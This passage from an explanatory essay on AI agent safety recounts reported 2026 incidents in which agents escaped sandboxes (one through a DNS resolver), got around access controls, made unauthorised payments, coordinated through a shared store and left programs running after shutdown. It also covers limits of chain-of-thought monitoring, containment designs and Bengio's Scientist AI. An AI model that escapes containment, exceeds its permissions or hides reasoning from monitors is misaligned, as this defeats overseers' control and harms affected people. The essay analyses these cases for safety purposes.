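A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that American accident investigators have. Platformer notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail. Both points are reasonable, since the public knows this much because a company chose to allow it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for broader access in serious cases, including permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents involving agents from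 major developers.

### OpenAI's other disclosures in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of agent misconduct had 19 entries, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Forlini reports that OpenAI added four cases from June to the list that week and hadn't known about three of them until August or September, so for months OpenAI couldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that its boundary was closed.

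Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that some of the incidents OpenAI has acknowledged since July were cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some incidents, agents also leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and on 18 August it announced tighter controls on its sandboxes. On 20 September another agent got out of its sandbox. As Kahn describes it, the agent was working on an information-search task without internet access, but it could still use a DNS resolver, which converts website names into numerical addresses. It sent questions through the resolver to a public chatbot.

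The resolver is in the same position in the graph as the package store. To look up an address, it may have to pass an agent's request to a computer outside the sandbox. This is easy to overlook because the resolver seems to do nothing except look up addresses. OpenAI said the escape exposed a gap in its network controls. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for a second time, until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system with more simulated attacks.

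## What remains true and what designers can restore

The agent that sent questions out through OpenAI's DNS resolver was running on a stateless model. Each call took in text, returned text and kept nothing, as in the shirt example. The loop, tools, memory and network connection changed the system around the model but not the model itself. People who defend the old picture are right about this, but some infer too much from it.

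### What "ontologically stateless" means for safety

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with memory and tools. They define a normal agent as one that an observer can tell apart from its surroundings, that stays the same agent within and across sessions, and that doesn't contradict itself. A language model stores nothing, can answer the same question in two ways, and may change its answer when someone rewords the question. They say memory doesn't fix this, because it only gives the model more text to read, and the model can still contradict that text. If two agents share one model and part of a memory store, it is also unclear whether they are two agents or one.

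This is right about the model, but "stateless" is a misleading description of the agent. A computer's addition circuit also keeps nothing from one sum to the next, but the computer has state because it stores the results in memory. An agent likewise has its state in its context and environment. Perrier and Bennett show that a model may use its record badly, which is a reliability problem that depends on the task. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, GPT-4.1-mini stayed consistent for more than a million moves because the scaffold gave it a short, exact record each time.

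Statelessness, which Perrier and Bennett treat as a defect, also lets investigators restore the exact context in which an agent acted, change one line and call the model again. Suppose an agent forwarded confidential messages after reading an email. An investigator runs the saved context 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent forwards the messages in 90 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email made the difference. The model keeps nothing between runs, so no trial can affect a later one. The investigator does need a complete copy of the context and harmless stand-ins for the tools.

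A system built on such a model can still carry out a long plan. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which kept handing out work. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in however many agents there were by Perrier and Bennett's criteria. Unreliability doesn't make a system safe. An agent that loses track of earlier text may drop a harmful plan, but it may also drop a warning, as Ash did when an impostor opened a new channel.

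### The case for agents that plan in plain English

If an agent carries its plans forward as text, people can read them. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes language agents much safer than other kinds of advanced AI. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants each have a file of observations, goals and plans in English. A program feeds the important entries to a language model, which writes the next day's plan. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, starts with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking for votes.

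Older agents learned their goals from a numerical reward, and often learned goals their designers didn't intend. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over instead. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them even after it had more than it could use. A language agent gets its goal as a sentence, so nobody has to translate the goal into a reward. A monitor can also search the agent's files for plans to gain power, and shut the agent down if it finds any.

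Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on this, starting from an estimate by Carlsmith. Given human-level AI, he put the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones at 0.4. He then gave 0.65 to some systems seeking power, 0.4 to their permanently disempowering humanity, and 0.95 to this being an existential catastrophe, each assuming the steps before it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest dividing the first and third numbers by ten and the second by two:

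$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

A more cautious version of their calculation gives 1.9%.

Both tenfold reductions rely heavily on the same premise, that the text in the files drives the agent. If it is false, both lose much of their benefit at once. Suppose someone is 70% confident in the premise, and the risk is the original 10% if it is false. The overall risk is then $0.7 \times 0.0005 + 0.3 \times 0.10 \approx 0.03$, about sixty times the 0.0005 that applies if the premise is true. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case where the premise is false.

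They considered the objection that the model might have goals of its own. They replied that nobody tells the model its output is driving an agent, and that its weights don't change during use, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could see it. The first reply is out of date, since developers now train models to act as agents and put tool descriptions in the prompt. In the second, they overlooked that a stateless system can follow a plan without storing it, as a chess program does. Models can also mark text in ways that readers miss, as the experiments on implicit memory showed.

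The argument about rewards holds up less well. It assumed that a model gets its goals from a sentence, but developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks with automatic scoring. This allows the same kind of mistake that produced the flipped Lego brick, and training now puts that mistake in the model's weights. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could state the limits of their task in a sentence, and they went past those limits anyway. Still, readable reasoning helps detect misconduct even when it doesn't prevent it. OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught such reasoning before the break-in.

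### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, alongside other safeguards, but warns that this monitoring is imperfect and that the reasoning may not stay informative. The reasoning is informative partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it usually has to work through a long series of dependent steps in written tokens. It can complete a short series while computing a single token, which leaves no trace of those steps in the text.

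AISI has used mathematics problems to measure how much reasoning models can do without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology desk, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times estimate difficulty for a person, and the kinds of thinking that misconduct requires may be harder or easier for a model than mathematics. But a student would need far less than 40 minutes to decide to leave an embarrassing fact out of a report.

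Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models hide things unprompted. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than they expected.

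The cause is hard to remove, because it is closely tied to what makes models better. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without written steps, as do some architectural changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers several times and so can take more steps in sequence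 before it writes anything. Lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so developers who want a better base model will tend to get one that needs to write out less of its reasoning.

Further training may recover some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning $R$ for how much it tells a reader about the output $Y$. In information theory, this quantity is the mutual information, here for a given prompt $x$:

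$$I(R; Y \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid R, x)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first degraded on purpose. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had degraded. But reasoning can predict an action perfectly and omit the motive. "I will now delete the backup" tells a monitor what comes next, but not why.

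Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument still applies to plans that are too long for a model to form without writing out its reasoning, and AISI also considers monitoring useful for them. That class of plans is shrinking, so designers need limits that work whether or not anyone can read the model's reasoning.

### Fresh environments and separate stores

A fresh environment restores the reset assumption. The operator starts each task from the same saved copy of a machine and destroys the machine afterwards. In OpenAI's shared store, each run added something that later runs could read. If every run starts from the same contents $M_0$, then

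$$\tau_i \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid x_i, M_0)$$

and nothing that one run writes can reach the next through the store. Destroying the old machine matters too, because some of OpenAI's agents left programs behind to report after they had shut down. During training, one connection between runs remains even so, since each update to the weights passes something from earlier episodes to later ones.

An agent that starts fresh loses its memory of earlier conversations, including its warnings. In Packer and colleagues' test, GPT-4 recalled earlier conversations far worse from a summary than from the full record, and an agent that starts fresh has neither. The operator can reduce this loss by carrying over only the entries that the user has approved. This would keep a note about the user's nut allergy while dropping an upload address that came from a stranger.

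Fresh environments don't isolate runs that take place at the same time. For that, the independence assumption, each run needs its own store as well as its own login. Withdrawing the shared login in July didn't stop OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages through the rebuilt store. A better arrangement starts with a frozen collection of packages, $S_0$, and gives each agent a private copy:

$$A \leftrightarrow S_A \leftarrow S_0 \rightarrow S_B \leftrightarrow B$$

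No arrow leads into $S_0$, so $A$ cannot affect $B$ unless they share something else. If two agents run on one machine, for example, one could still signal the other by varying the load, as Lampson described.

Agents can't get a missing package from a frozen collection. If the collection contains 99% of the packages agents ask for, and the gaps are independent, about 18% of tasks that need 20 packages will lack at least one. This is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another when they couldn't get files their tasks required. Stricter isolation can leave more tasks without the files they need, which gives agents more reason to probe the boundary. Designers should check that each task is possible within the boundary, or reward the agent for reporting that it isn't.

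Separate stores also prevent legitimate teamwork. Pooling discoveries made OpenAI's agents better at escaping, and it would also make them better at finding bugs or designing experiments.

### Permissions and time limits outside the model

Read-only access restores the inert-output assumption for one resource at a time. If an agent's login can read a database but can't change it, a delete command will fail whatever the model writes. A login like this would have saved PocketOS's data. Somebody else then has to make the changes. An agent can work on a copy and submit the finished result for a person to accept. This takes longer, but the person has one proposal to judge instead of hundreds of commands. Read-only access doesn't restore the trusted-input assumption, because the agent can still read text written by strangers. On the internet, even a request to read a page can carry data out in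 its address.

Narrow permissions restore part of the closed-boundary assumption. Software outside the model keeps a list of the folders, programs and addresses an agent may use, and blocks everything else. Cartagena and Teixeira's controls cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points without much change in the models' behavior. CaMeL's stricter control of tool calls reduced performance on AgentDojo by seven points.

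Narrower permissions make a cybersecurity test safer to run but less like the attack it is supposed to predict, so repairing the closed-boundary assumption can weaken the test-transfer assumption. AISI had given agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It reported the incident in August and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October.

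A list of permissions also covers only the channels its designer thought of. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories locked their systems down after the summer's escapes while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. The September escape at OpenAI supports this argument, since it went through the DNS resolver a month after the company announced tighter sandbox controls.

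Short episodes help restore test transfer because testers can run many complete episodes. With 10,000 steps, they can run 20 episodes of 500 steps or 200 episodes of 50. Short episodes also limit drift. In the earlier 500-step example with a rising error rate, 78% of runs had at least one serious error. If the operator divides the work into ten fresh episodes and the error rate climbs at the same pace within each, the figure falls to about 45%. Even shorter episodes can't reduce it below 39%, the figure for a constant 0.1% error rate.

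The drawback is that hand-overs between episodes can lose information. If each of the nine hand-overs has a 98% chance of passing on everything the next episode needs, about one task in six will lose something. This calculation leaves out errors that a bad hand-over can carry forward. The July incident is weak evidence in favor of short runs, since agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The operating system has to enforce the limit on run length so that the agent can't extend it, as the AI Scientist tried to do.

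### Scientist AI, a predictor without aims

All these designs leave the model as it is, but Yoshua Bengio wants to replace it with a predictor that has no aims. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The first paper on his proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, and whose only actions are to compute probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to train it. The method is meant to make it very unlikely that preferences develop during training at all, whereas older work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence.

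Training starts with software that rewrites the data, labeling each item as either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a record that somebody said something. "The Earth orbits the Sun" goes in as a fact. A claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is accelerating upward goes in as a record of what the society said in 2025. The claim's truth is a separate, unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

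The example of a company that calls its product safe, from *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026), shows why this matters. Suppose 90% of such products are safe, and companies say so 99% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. After reading the statement, the predictor should give a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.91$$

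The statement has barely changed the estimate. A model that imitates company statements would simply continue with more assurances.

The predictor $Q$ takes a question $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes this number toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a prior that can favour simpler causal explanations. The predictor can answer directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which the predictor then evaluates and averages over. Bengio and colleagues define $Q$ as stateless, with no writable memory between queries, and consider this an extra safeguard. $Q$ is close to the function this discussion began with, except that it returns a probability instead of a reply.

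Their main safeguard is consequence-invariant training. Developers may penalize the predictor for forecasting the future badly, but may never reward it for what happens after people use its forecasts. They can't even choose between two versions by seeing which does better after release. Formally, let $\sigma$ be any exchange of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. The training objective $J$ has to satisfy

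$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the same condition, applied to the predictor itself, with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction. Because up and down are interchangeable, an invariant predictor that pulls the number toward 5 must pull it just as strongly toward −5, so it can't hold the number at 5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still hold the number at 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

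Designers can also set an explicit rule for forecasts that change their own outcomes. In the earlier bank example, three different forecasts would each come true if published. The scaffold around the predictor would choose among them by a written rule, such as preferring the least harmful. Choosing a forecast still means deciding whether the bank is likely to fail, but auditors can read the rule behind the choice.

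Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the risk of a specified harm. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 1,000 if it releases it. The odds rise about tenfold, so their natural logarithm rises by about 2.3. If the limit on that increase is 1, the system withholds the answer.

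So far the paper's results are mathematical. It proves that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant, and it bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let a specified harm through its own guardrail too often:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is found by taking the share of predictors that are dangerous at each level of accuracy, before training favours some over others, and choosing the largest. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply it by a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

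The bound compares only equally accurate predictors, so it holds even though training finds accurate predictors, which are extremely rare among random networks. But the conclusion depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small, which Bengio and colleagues make plausible but do not measure. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve and leave the algorithm for later. They suggest that experiments on a retrained language model could provide evidence, although the real predictor would not start from a language model.

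The design offers an attractive defense against prompt injection, because an email that says "delete all files" would enter the data as a record of what somebody wrote. But Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover prompt injection, hostile queries, misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

The guarantees also exclude the safety of agents built on the predictor, so the old objection to tool AI still applies. A short script can query the predictor for the probability that each of a hundred actions will achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The system would then have a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule this out, but reply that any agency should be in explicit code, where people can inspect it and the predictor can block harmful steps. This is a better kind of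 readability than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had, because the goal in the script actually determines which action the system chooses. However, a customer could still remove the guardrail by deleting the line that calls it.

The objection is weaker against the use LawZero emphasizes, as a guardrail for other systems. In the example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch and the predictor estimates what would happen. This deliberately puts the predictor in a loop, and the economic pressure Gwern described could even help, because a reliable checker lets companies remove human approvals. But the agent can keep proposing variations. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting one through, compared with about 3% if the scaffold stops it after three.
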